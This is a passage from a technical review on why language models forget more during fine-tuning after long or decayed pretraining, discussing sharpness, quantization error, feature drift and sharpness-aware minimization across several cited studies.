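Rofin and colleagues titled one section of their paper "Catastrophic Overtraining is Caused by Sharpening". Elsewhere, they acknowledge that the evidence linking learning-rate decay to sharpness is correlational and that they cannot strictly claim causality. To test the link directly, they trained two copies of a late SmolLM3 checkpoint. They trained one at a constant learning rate for 2,000 steps, and the other at the same rate for 1,000 steps before decaying it linearly to zero. The two copies had similar sharpness throughout, and it even seemed to fall slightly.

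They suggest that the test was too short or that a change in training data disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, and the decay in the test covered about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in the original decay. Still, they did not find the predicted effect in their only direct test of whether decay raises sharpness.

### Rounding errors as a second test

Quantization is another way to measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights. It saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Quantization involves no further training, so the damage it causes doesn't depend on what a new domain teaches the model.

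In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied checkpoints from six families of open models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They rounded the weights to three or four bits and measured the relative increase in loss, called the quantization error. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, the error is 5%.

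In SmolLM3, this error rose at the start of pretraining, stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply when the learning rate decayed. In the OLMo-2 models, it grew slowly under the cosine schedule and quickly during the steeper decay of mid-training. Some other models had less regular results. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the start, possibly because of numerical problems, but its error also increased as the learning rate fell.

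Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that came closer to a causal test than the published checkpoints could. They trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points, they copied the model and decayed the copy's learning rate to zero. Each copy had the same history as the main run until its decay began, so the decay explains why the two then diverged.

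Quantization error rose during every decay, and the final errors were similar whether the model had seen about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. The Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace also rose sharply during the decays. During the constant stage, the top eigenvalue rose early, but the other large eigenvalues stayed low. During decay, all 25 eigenvalues that the researchers tracked increased. Decay therefore made the surface steeper in many directions, which would also make random changes to the weights more harmful.

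This is the clearest evidence that learning-rate decay can sharpen a language model, but the model was small and the experiment measured quantization error rather than forgetting. Quantization and fine-tuning also move the weights in different directions, so a model that is sensitive to one isn't necessarily sensitive to the other.

The experiments also weigh against the idea that the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes because gradients tend to grow near the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared AdamW with AdamC, a variant designed to prevent this growth. AdamC reduced the final spike in the gradient, but the quantization error was almost the same.

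Averaging several recent checkpoints lowered the loss without making the model as sensitive to quantization as learning-rate decay did. Before quantization, the averaged model had a lower loss than the model with a constant learning rate, but a higher loss than the models with decay. After quantization to three bits, it had a lower loss than all of the models with decay. The curvature measurements suggest that averaging finds a flatter region, so lowering the loss doesn't always require as much sharpening as decay produces.

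### More text, a lower learning rate or limited capacity

Earlier researchers had concluded that quantization error grows because models train on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced this result with cosine learning-rate schedules. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, however, the error grew more slowly with the amount of training text in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

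The cosine schedule may also explain part of the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, but longer runs spent more time at low learning rates. The learning rate was below a tenth of its peak for nearly the last fifth of training, which was about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest, so the longest run had far more time to sharpen.

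The amount of text may still have an effect of its own. The 70-million-weight model became somewhat harder to quantize with more text, even under the schedule that separated the amount of text from decay. The 160-million-weight model was trained on at most about 600 tokens per weight, compared with about 4,000 in the longest runs of Springer and colleagues' 30-million-weight models, so an effect of very long training could have been too small to notice in the larger model.

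Limited capacity is another possible explanation. A model has a fixed number of weights, so the better it fits its pretraining text, the more it may have to give up to fit something new. This would explain why overtraining harmed OLMo-1B but not larger models. Rofin and colleagues argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning learning rate affects forgetting even among models that reach the same training loss on the new data. Limited capacity also can't explain the damage from random noise or rounding, since neither adds anything new for the model to store.

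In a more plausible version of the capacity argument, a model that fits its pretraining text very well may need more precise weights, so any change would do more damage. This is close to the description-length idea that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used to motivate flat minima. It could also explain why SmolLM3 became more sensitive as the learning rate decayed, since its loss on held-out text fell over the same period.

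To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare models that fit the text equally well. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, at a similar loss, models trained with a higher peak learning rate had lower quantization error. The sensitivity of the weights therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the fit, though capacity may determine how much damage a given schedule can do.

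The evidence is strongest for the effect of learning-rate decay on curvature, which is supported by both a controlled experiment and a theory. The evidence that curvature affects forgetting comes mostly from comparing checkpoints that also differ in how much they have learned. Watts and colleagues test this link more directly in their SAM experiments.

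## What happens to the learned representations

Sharper models seem to change their internal features more during fine-tuning, but no experiment on a real language model has yet shown that sharpness is the cause. A rise in loss on the original domain doesn't prove that the features changed, because fine-tuning can raise that loss by altering only the last layer, which turns the final activations into token scores. In that case the features are unchanged and the representation isn't brittle.

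The idea that fine-tuning damages features is older than the work on catastrophic overtraining. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and worsen performance out of distribution (recounted in Xia, 2026, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*). Proposed remedies include averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weight matrices. Researchers have recently studied whether sharpness makes the distortion worse.

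### Measuring a rotation of the features

Rofin and colleagues measure feature drift with the mean principal angle, which compares the main directions in which activations vary before and after fine-tuning. They take the activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For one layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the activations of the base model in one matrix and those of the fine-tuned model in another, with one row per activation vector. Subtract the average row from each matrix.
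2. For each model, find the k perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. (These are the top right singular vectors of the matrix.)
3. Take the dot product of every direction from the base model with every direction from the fine-tuned one. The singular values of the resulting k × k matrix are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets of directions.
4. Convert the cosines to angles and average them.

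The result is zero for identical models and 90 degrees, or about 1.57 radians, if the two sets of directions are perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the base model encodes four inputs as (4, 2), (−2, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 1). Subtracting their average, (1, 2), leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vary most along the horizontal axis, so for k = 1 the main direction is (1, 0). If fine-tuning rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees, the main direction becomes (0.87, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is 0.87, which is the cosine of 30 degrees, so the mean principal angle is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians.

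Some changes leave the angle at zero. Adding (10, 0) to all four activations shifts only their average, which step 1 removes. Swapping the activations of the first two inputs also has no effect, because the set of activations stays the same. With k = 1, most changes along the vertical axis don't affect the angle either, even if the output layer uses that axis. On the other hand, a 30-degree rotation could be harmless if the next layer's weights rotated to match.

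Rofin and colleagues checked the angle against a second measure in Google's open model Gemma 3 1B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, here with about 16,000 entries. At four layers, they ran the activations of the base and fine-tuned models through the same autoencoder and measured the distance between the results. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the angle during fine-tuning.

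The distance is a useful check on the angle because it should detect a common shift, which the angle misses. The two measures agree, which suggests that the angle missed little in these runs. However, any two measures of drift tend to rise together as fine-tuning continues, and neither shows whether the drift damages old abilities.

### Learning rates and drift at equal fine-tuning loss

Rofin and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects drift by fine-tuning four open models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the Anthropic-HH conversations at a range of learning rates. Each run ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or after 30,000 steps. They then compared runs at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Features had rotated further in the models trained at higher learning rates, and these models scored lower on six tests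 of general ability. A second data set, Tülu 3, gave similar results, although most of the forgetting there happened right at the start of training.

Comparing models at equal loss rules out the simplest explanation, that the models with high learning rates forgot more because they had fitted the new data better. But their weights may still have moved further. Rofin and colleagues argue that models with the same loss have moved equally far with respect to the fine-tuning objective, but the second-order formula for forgetting depends on distance in weight space, which can differ between such models. The comparison also uses the loss on training examples, so a model with a higher learning rate might still respond better to new conversations. Rofin and colleagues say they can't recommend how to balance that against forgetting.

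To find the reason, they examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning. For each step, they moved the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones and recorded the loss and the angle as the weights moved. On average, the angle grew in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Longer steps therefore cause more drift for each unit of reduction in loss.

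Suppose taking a fraction s of a full step lowers the loss by s − s²/2 and adds s units of drift. A full step then lowers the loss by 0.5 and a half step by 0.375. If every step follows the same curve, lowering the loss by 1.5 takes three full steps or four half steps. If drift adds up from step to step, the full steps add 3 units and the half steps add 2.

Random movement of the weights may be another reason. Luo and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on part of an artificial grammar, report that the time until a model stops producing the expressions left out of that part is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until it loses their representations is proportional to 1/η². These exponents follow from the distance the weights move, which is about ηt after t steps in a consistent direction but only about η√t after t steps in random directions. Cutting the learning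 rate to a tenth therefore makes the change in behaviour take 10 times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. If two models make the same progress on the new task, the one with ten times the learning rate will have taken a tenth as many steps, but its random movement will be about √10, or 3.2, times as large.

Luo and colleagues also found that weight decay made the network lose representations sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this. They saw a similar separation between fast and slow forgetting in a model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on only one.

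### Sharper checkpoints behave like higher learning rates

Rofin and colleagues then kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from different pretraining checkpoints. Later checkpoints, which were sharper by the Gaussian-noise proxy, overshot the point of lowest loss along a step more often, and their angle rose faster with step length. Raising the learning rate for a single checkpoint had the same two effects.

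A parabola explains the effect on the loss. If its curvature is h and its current slope is g, a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by

ηg²(1 − ηh/2).

Doubling either h or η shrinks the term in brackets by the same amount. For example, if ηh rises from 0.5 to 1, the term falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But this calculation doesn't involve the features, so it can't explain why they rotate faster. It also uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, whereas the proxy measures how sensitive the model's predictions are on pretraining text. The two may rise together, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

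In SmolLM3, the angle followed the same pattern as sharpness and forgetting. At each of four layers, it was about the same for checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate stage of pretraining and rose sharply for those from the decay stage.

The timing is consistent with decay raising sharpness, which then increases drift and causes forgetting. But it is equally consistent with decay changing the features directly while sharpness rises at the same time without causing the change.

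### How a feature is overwritten

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the learning-rate effect in a two-layer diagonal network, which is simple enough to show individual features disappearing. Each input coordinate xᵢ is one feature with its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the output is the sum of the terms uᵢvᵢxᵢ. If the product uᵢvᵢ is zero, the network ignores that feature.

The pretrained network uses coordinates 23 to 66 of its 100, and the new task needs coordinates 0 to 45, so coordinates 46 to 66 are useful only for the old task. Fine-tuning overwrites an old feature when it shrinks that feature's product towards zero.

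Fitting the new training data doesn't require erasing the old features. There are fewer examples than coordinates, so many different sets of products fit the data perfectly. For example, a network with two coordinates might have pretrained products (0, 1) and a single new training example, the input (1, 1) with the target 2, where the true rule for the new task is (2, 0). The products (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give an output of 2 and a loss of zero, but only (1, 1) keeps the old feature.

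Rofin and colleagues trained the network to nearly zero loss with small and large learning rates. The network stayed closer to its pretrained products with the small learning rate, and lost much more of the features that only the old task needed with the large one. They explain this with a theoretical result from Even and colleagues (2023). Large learning rates keep training near the limit of stability, which has the same effect as starting from smaller weights, so the solution depends less on the pretrained features.

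They also compared two runs that had the same learning rate but different initial sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian. The run that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. This comparison is useful because a diagonal network can be sharper without computing a different function, since its output depends on the products uᵢvᵢ while the trace depends on the sums uᵢ² + vᵢ². The same rescaling effect appears in the small network w₁w₂x. If both runs started with the same pretrained products, as the set-up implies, they had the same features and differed only in sharpness. Still, two runs of a network this simple are weak evidence about language models.

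The new data also determine which features are at risk. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a model in which fine-tuning cannot alter some of the old features because the new inputs do not vary along them. Likewise, in the diagonal network, if coordinate 50 is zero in every new example, the gradient for its weights is zero, so without weight decay the feature survives at any learning rate or sharpness. A representation that is brittle when the model trains on one domain may therefore be safe when it trains on another.

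### Networks that learn without changing their features

The checkpoint comparisons only measure how much features change. Graldi and colleagues controlled the amount of change with a setting called γ₀. They divided the network's output by γ₀√N, where N is the number of units in a layer. When γ₀ is close to zero, a tiny change in the hidden activations changes the output a lot, so the network can learn a task while its features barely move. This is called the lazy regime. When γ₀ is 1, the features have to change substantially, which is called the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

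Graldi and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. They used CKA to measure how much the features for earlier tasks changed during later ones. They measured forgetting as a relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%. Feature change and forgetting both stayed low until γ₀ reached about 0.1 and then rose steeply. The two correlated strongly across networks of different widths. Average accuracy over all tasks was also highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, because networks with a lower γ₀ learned each task less well and those with a higher γ₀ forgot more.

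This is better evidence that feature change leads to forgetting, because the experimenters set γ₀ themselves. But the learning rate in their set-up grows with γ₀². Graldi and colleagues suggest it may have become too high in the rich regime, which could explain some of the sudden rise in feature change.

The same experiments help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less. Under the usual scaling, making a network wider also makes it lazier, and it forgets less. Extra width did not reduce forgetting when the scaling kept the amount of feature learning constant. Width therefore seems to help only when it reduces feature change.

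Their theory connects features to forgetting. A small gradient step on a new example changes the output for an old example in proportion to K, the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. Each layer adds to K the similarity of the two inputs' features times the similarity of their backward signals (the gradients with respect to that layer's activations). If K is zero for every pair of old and new examples, a small step on the new data leaves the old outputs unchanged.

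Sharpness depends on the same gradients. If a network fits its old data perfectly and its loss is half the summed squared error, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian equal those of the matrix of K values among the old examples. Changing the features can therefore change sharpness, but so can changing the backward signals while the features stay the same. This means we can't draw definite conclusions about the features from a high top eigenvalue alone.

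In an appendix, Graldi and colleagues report a clear correlation between sharpness and forgetting across widths and values of γ₀. They measured sharpness by the top eigenvalue, rescaled to allow for differences in the learning rate. They describe their landscape results as preliminary. High sharpness in this experiment could be a result of forgetting instead of its cause, because they measured the curvature after each task, on data from all the earlier tasks, when some forgetting had already taken place. When γ₀ was above about 0.2, the trace was negative, so the network was no longer at a minimum of the combined loss.

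More feature learning can sometimes reduce forgetting. When Graldi and colleagues divided the TinyImageNet photographs into five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting fell once γ₀, which controls the amount of feature learning, passed a certain level. The features changed a lot during the first task but much less during later ones, probably because the later tasks could use features learned in the first. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect. It suggests that broad early training can protect features by reducing the need for later changes.

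### How SAM can change features without flatness

Training for flatness might seem a good way to test whether sharpness affects features. The difficulty is that SAM can change what a network learns by another route, as Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue. (Springer is also the first author of the later study of catastrophic overtraining.)

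One study used images with two features that both helped to predict the label, such as a bird and its background. Ordinary training tends to learn the easier feature well and neglect the harder one. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen activations, measured how well the network had learned each feature. Training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) reduced the probe's error on the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% for photographs of celebrities and from 12.7% to 10.2% for images that combined a photograph with a handwritten digit. For the birds, the error fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, but the results varied by about 2 points between runs.

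SAM computes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a toy problem, Springer and colleagues found that moving to this point reduces the output weight of the easy feature relative to that of the hard one. Suppose the output weights are 4 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard feature, and that in one example the easy feature is 1, favouring the correct class, while the hard feature is −1, favouring the wrong one. The score for the correct class is 4 − 1 = 3, so the logistic loss scales the example's contribution to the gradient by 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. If the easy weight is 2 at SAM's nearby point, the score is 1 and the scaling factor is 0.27, more than five times as large. The network therefore keeps learning from examples that the easy feature already gets right. It also learns the hard feature faster relative to the easy one, because the hard feature's output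 weight rises from a quarter of the easy one's to a half, which increases its share of each update.

Springer and colleagues tested whether these two effects were enough by building them directly into ordinary training on the toy problem. Either effect alone improved the hard feature, and together they matched the simplified version of SAM they were studying. On real images, they confirmed that SAM spreads the weight more evenly across examples, but they couldn't check the effect on learning speed directly, so flatness may still contribute in that setting. But if a model trained with SAM forgets less, this could be because it learned different features to begin with.

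### Whether drift means a brittle representation

Feature drift predicts forgetting in some settings. Xia fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept on photographs from other classes. Across 48 runs, the similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning, measured by CKA, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of accuracy kept. On a task of recognizing pet breeds, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached similar accuracy (88.3% and 89.9%). But full fine-tuning kept 21.8% of the original accuracy on the other photographs, with a feature similarity of 0.68, while LoRA kept 97.7%, with a similarity of 0.94.

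The distance the weights moved was a less reliable guide to forgetting. In one run, Xia trained only the last block of layers, and the weights changed more than in a full fine-tuning run with a lower learning rate. Yet the model kept 83.8% of its original accuracy, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. The study was small and covered one family of models. The learning rate also affected both drift and forgetting, so the correlation between them doesn't show that one caused the other.

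A model can also forget without the kind of drift that the mean principal angle measures. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of made-up biographies, A and B, and then on new people's biographies, which overlapped only with set B. The model's recall of set A collapsed, then partly recovered even though those biographies never reappeared, and later declined slowly.

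Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift shared across the old representations. In a simplified memory model, the internal codes for different people share a component, so every update for a new person also pushes the representations of all the old people in nearly the same direction. This shift biases the model toward answers that are common among the new facts and masks the facts in set A, but it barely changes how the old representations relate to each other. As the model learns the new facts individually, its normalization layer makes the shift counterproductive, and training reverses it. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

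Centring removes a pure shift of this kind, as it removed the (10, 0) in the two-unit example, so the mean principal angle stays at zero. Recall could therefore fall sharply without changing the angle. The slower decline fits the description of a brittle representation more closely, because changes to individual facts accumulate and training doesn't reverse them.

Features can also change while the information in them survives. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately the best linear classifier, or probe, could perform an old task from the network's features before and after training on a new task. Its accuracy often fell only slightly, even without protection against forgetting. In one setting of a synthetic model in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), accuracy on the old task fell by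 0.26 but the accuracy of a new probe fell by only 0.12, so more than half of the apparent loss arose because the old output layer no longer matched the features.

Some information does seem to disappear. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear translation of the changed features restored most but usually not all of image classifiers' accuracy on the old task. Probes can also make the damage look smaller than it is, because they are trained on examples from the old task that are no longer available to the fine-tuned model. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not straightforwardly prove that the network has kept meaningful knowledge of the task.

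Drift may even be necessary for learning. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) held an old representation in place while a network practised old examples. This reduced drift but made the network worse at learning later tasks. A model that drifts more may therefore simply be adapting more.

Testing whether sharpness causes harmful drift would require models that start with the same features but differ in sharpness. No published experiment seems to have done this in a language model. The checkpoints of Rofin and colleagues differ in what they have learned, and SAM may have changed the features of the models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*.

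Rescaling attention weights could help test whether sharpness itself increases drift and forgetting. Multiplying the matrix W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every activation in the residual stream unchanged. Researchers could fine-tune the original and rescaled models in the same way, then compare their drift and forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. If the sharper model drifted and forgot more, its initial features could not be the reason, because both models started with the same ones. However, the rescaling would also change how far each matrix moves relative to its size, and sharpness added this way may not behave like the sharpness that builds up during pretraining.

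## Whether training for flatness reduces forgetting

In most tests, language models forgot less during fine-tuning if researchers had pretrained them for flatness. The researchers chose the optimizer or the learning rate themselves, so these results are stronger evidence than comparisons of published checkpoints. But the evidence that these training methods reduce forgetting is stronger than the evidence that flatness is the reason.

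### How SAM works

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021. It aims for a low loss at the worst point within a distance ρ of the current weights. Searching for that point at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with a single step uphill:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
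4. Go back to θ and update the weights from there, using the second gradient.

For a small ρ, the second gradient is approximately

g + ρHg/‖g‖,

where H is the Hessian. This is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM lowers the loss L and the length of its gradient together. Training usually leaves the weights slightly to one side of a minimum, where the gradient is longer if the curvature is higher. Shortening the gradient therefore favours flat regions.

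The small network with output w₁w₂x and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows the effect. Suppose training starts at (2, 0.51) with a learning rate of 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent settles near (2, 0.5), where the top eigenvalue is about 4.2. SAM with ρ = 0.1 keeps crossing the curve of minima because its uphill step prevents the gradient from vanishing. Each crossing brings the two weights slightly closer in size. After about a thousand steps they are close to (1, 1), where the top eigenvalue is about 2. The network computes the same function at both points, so here SAM changes only how the network responds to later weight changes.

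The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of each training step.

The kind of sharpness that SAM lowers depends on the batch size. According to a theory by Wen and colleagues (2023), SAM lowers the top eigenvalue of the Hessian if each step uses the whole training set, and the trace if each step uses one example. Suppose there are two examples, and the loss on each has a curvature of 10 along its own axis and 0 along the other's. The average loss has a curvature of 5 along both axes, so the curvature along a full-data step is 5, which is the top eigenvalue. A step on one example follows that example's steep axis, where its loss has a curvature of 10, which equals the trace for the average loss.

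Watts and colleagues tested SAM in pretraining and expected it to lower the trace. Their batches held 256 text sequences of up to about a thousand tokens each, which is far from a single example, so the theory is only a rough guide. Lowering either the trace or the top eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee low curvature in the direction that fine-tuning will take.

### Pretraining with SAM

Watts and colleagues carried out more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or SAM. They then fine-tuned the models on five data sets: StarCoder (source code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (music). The SAM runs used ρ = 0.05. They also used the learning rates that gave AdamW its lowest pretraining loss, which favoured AdamW.

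They fine-tuned each model at dozens of learning rates and plotted its loss on the new data against its loss on web text, so that they could compare models that had learned the new data equally well.

The models pretrained with SAM forgot less across all three sizes and all five data sets. For the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning to the same loss on code raised the web-text loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. Perplexity on web text rose by about 65% with AdamW and 11% with SAM.

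The benefit was largest for code and music and smallest for Tülu-3, probably because Tülu-3's text is closest to web text. At the same number of training tokens per weight, the benefit was also larger in the models with 60 and 150 million weights than in those with 20 million.

SAM's advantage on code grew as pretraining went from 12 to 192 billion tokens, because the AdamW models became increasingly prone to forgetting. The amount of text may not be the only reason, because the longer runs also used lower peak learning rates, and a separate experiment showed that a lower peak rate itself increases forgetting. The rate that minimizes pretraining loss falls as training gets longer, so the 60-million-weight model had a peak rate of 0.001 in the shortest run and 0.0003 in the longest. The change in rate doesn't affect the comparison between SAM and AdamW at a given amount of text, since both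 used the same rate.

SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal web-text loss before fine-tuning. They matched the loss because SAM usually left it about the same or slightly worse, so SAM might have helped only because it learns more slowly and hadn't yet reached the stage where catastrophic overtraining begins. Once the pretraining loss of the AdamW models had fallen to about 3.43, further pretraining made them worse at web text after fine-tuning on code, music or StackMathQA. The SAM models kept improving with more pretraining, up to the longest runs.

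This control makes slow learning an unlikely explanation. But two models with the same loss may have learned different features, and the SAM model may have needed more text to reach that loss.

SAM also made the models less sensitive to weight changes that don't come from training. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, rounding the weights of the 60-million-weight model to four bits raised its loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After the longest runs, the increase was two to three times as large with AdamW as with SAM. Adding random noise to the weights gave the same pattern. The norm of the noise in each layer was a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, between 0.9% and 2.5%, so a difference in scale between layers can't explain the result.

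SAM also added to the benefit of elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights the old task depends on. Among models fine-tuned on code or music with this penalty, those pretrained with SAM forgot less than those pretrained with AdamW.

### Higher learning rates and shorter decay

The edge of stability suggests a way to keep a model flat that takes less compute. A higher learning rate lowers the limit on sharpness, and a shorter decay gives the model less time to sharpen at the end of training. Watts and colleagues tested both with AdamW on the 60-million-weight model, pretrained on 192 billion tokens.

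Among five peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003, 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss. But forgetting after fine-tuning on code and damage from four-bit rounding both kept decreasing as the rate rose to 0.003.

The best length for the learning-rate decay again depended on the goal. Pretraining loss was lowest when the decay took up the last 20% of training, but a 5% decay, the shortest tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. Shorter decays also made the model more resistant to rounding and noise.

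Learning rates affected forgetting in the same way as SAM even though none of these runs used it, which suggests that SAM's benefit does not come only from some peculiarity of its uphill step. The results also show that a developer who picks the settings with the lowest pretraining loss can end up with a model that forgets more.

### SAM at the end of pretraining

Because a model sharpens most while its learning rate decays, SAM may be needed only at that stage. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-weight model with AdamW and switched to SAM for the final 10% of training. This kept much of SAM's benefit but increased training compute by about 10% instead of 100%. In an earlier workshop version of *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, they called this method Sharpness-Aware Warmup-stable Decay.

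They then tried a similar recipe on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They started from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Those 50 billion tokens are about 1.2% of the total, so SAM added little to the total training compute.

Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks, and the AdamW model averaged 43.2. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned both models on four data sets and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. They measured forgetting as the fall in the benchmark average from 43.2, so the SAM model's initial shortfall of 0.3 points counted as forgetting. Even so, the SAM model forgot 31% less after training on MetaMath (mathematics problems), 22% less after StackMathQA and 35% less after Tülu-3.

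The paper contradicts itself about the fourth data set, MusicPile. According to the results section, the SAM model was more robust on all four data sets, but according to the conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The appendix plots curves for MusicPile without quantifying the difference, and the results section gives percentages only for the other three. The statement in the conclusion is probably correct, because it is more specific and goes against the paper's main claim. That would mean SAM helped on three of the four data sets.

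The failure on MusicPile is surprising because music was among the data sets where SAM helped the small models most. But the main experiments on small models used SAM throughout pretraining and measured forgetting by the loss on web text instead of by benchmarks.

The 31% figure for MetaMath doesn't measure forgetting alone. One of the ten benchmarks is GSM8K, and MetaMath consists partly of rewritten problems from the GSM8K training set. Fine-tuning on MetaMath can therefore raise one of the scores in the average.

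GSM8K also accounts for most of SAM's advantage after rounding to four bits, which lowered the average to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. Measured from 43.2, the drop was 40% smaller with SAM. But the GSM8K score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 with AdamW and only from 42.5 to 35.2 with SAM. On the other nine benchmarks together, the drop was only 17% smaller with SAM by the same calculation. The comparison is encouraging evidence that the method works in a billion-weight model, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which benchmarks are used.

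### Pretraining without any decay

Leaving out learning-rate decay is the simplest way to avoid the sharpening it causes. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this in models with one and eight billion weights. They compared a constant learning rate after warmup with six schedules that lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu-3 instructions and chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

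Before fine-tuning, the models trained with a constant learning rate had a higher pretraining loss than the best result with decay, by 0.071 in the smaller model and 0.127 in the larger. But after fine-tuning, they had the highest average scores on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and academic knowledge, by 0.3 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger.

The constant learning rate also gave the best final scores, by 0.7 to 1.4 points, in four further comparisons that added a mid-training stage, extended pretraining to 2 trillion tokens, or did both. In one of these, Yano and colleagues pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model at a constant rate and then lowered the rate during mid-training. This model scored highest before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was 2.5 points behind the model whose rate was never lowered.

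In the one-billion-parameter model, decay made the trace of the Hessian two to three times as large. Across the schedules, a larger trace was associated with a lower score after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). Because the first experiment had only seven schedules, this correlation is not quite significant at the 5% level. The schedules also differed in ways other than sharpness.

These scores measure forgetting only indirectly, because the average includes both an instruction-following test, which depends largely on what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a knowledge test, which depends more on what it retained from pretraining. Yano and colleagues also used different tests before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting the scores wouldn't give the amount forgotten.

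The gain may have another explanation. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss quickly, because the weights stop jumping around and settle. A model pretrained at a constant rate has not yet had this drop in loss, but fine-tuning at a much lower rate may provide part of it. The model's scores before fine-tuning may therefore understate what it has learned, which could explain why the rankings reversed even if flatness played no part.

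### Flattening the loss after pretraining

SAM flattens the loss it trains on, which is the web-text loss during pretraining and the loss on the new data during fine-tuning. The curvature of the web-text loss at the starting weights is already fixed when fine-tuning begins, so using SAM during fine-tuning can protect old abilities only by changing how the weights move. For example, it might lead to a solution that is closer to the starting weights or in a direction that harms those abilities less.

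Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, applied SAM at this later stage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with seven billion weights on the Alpaca instructions, then trained it on another data set with either AdamW or SAM. Before the second data set, the model averaged 51.92 on tests of knowledge, understanding, reasoning and exam questions. The table gives its score afterwards.

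| Second data set | AdamW, two epochs | AdamW, one epoch | SAM, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 45.84 | 45.39 | 51.55 |
| Open-Platypus (reasoning) | 45.22 | 45.05 | 52.23 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 45.12 | 45.65 | 48.91 |

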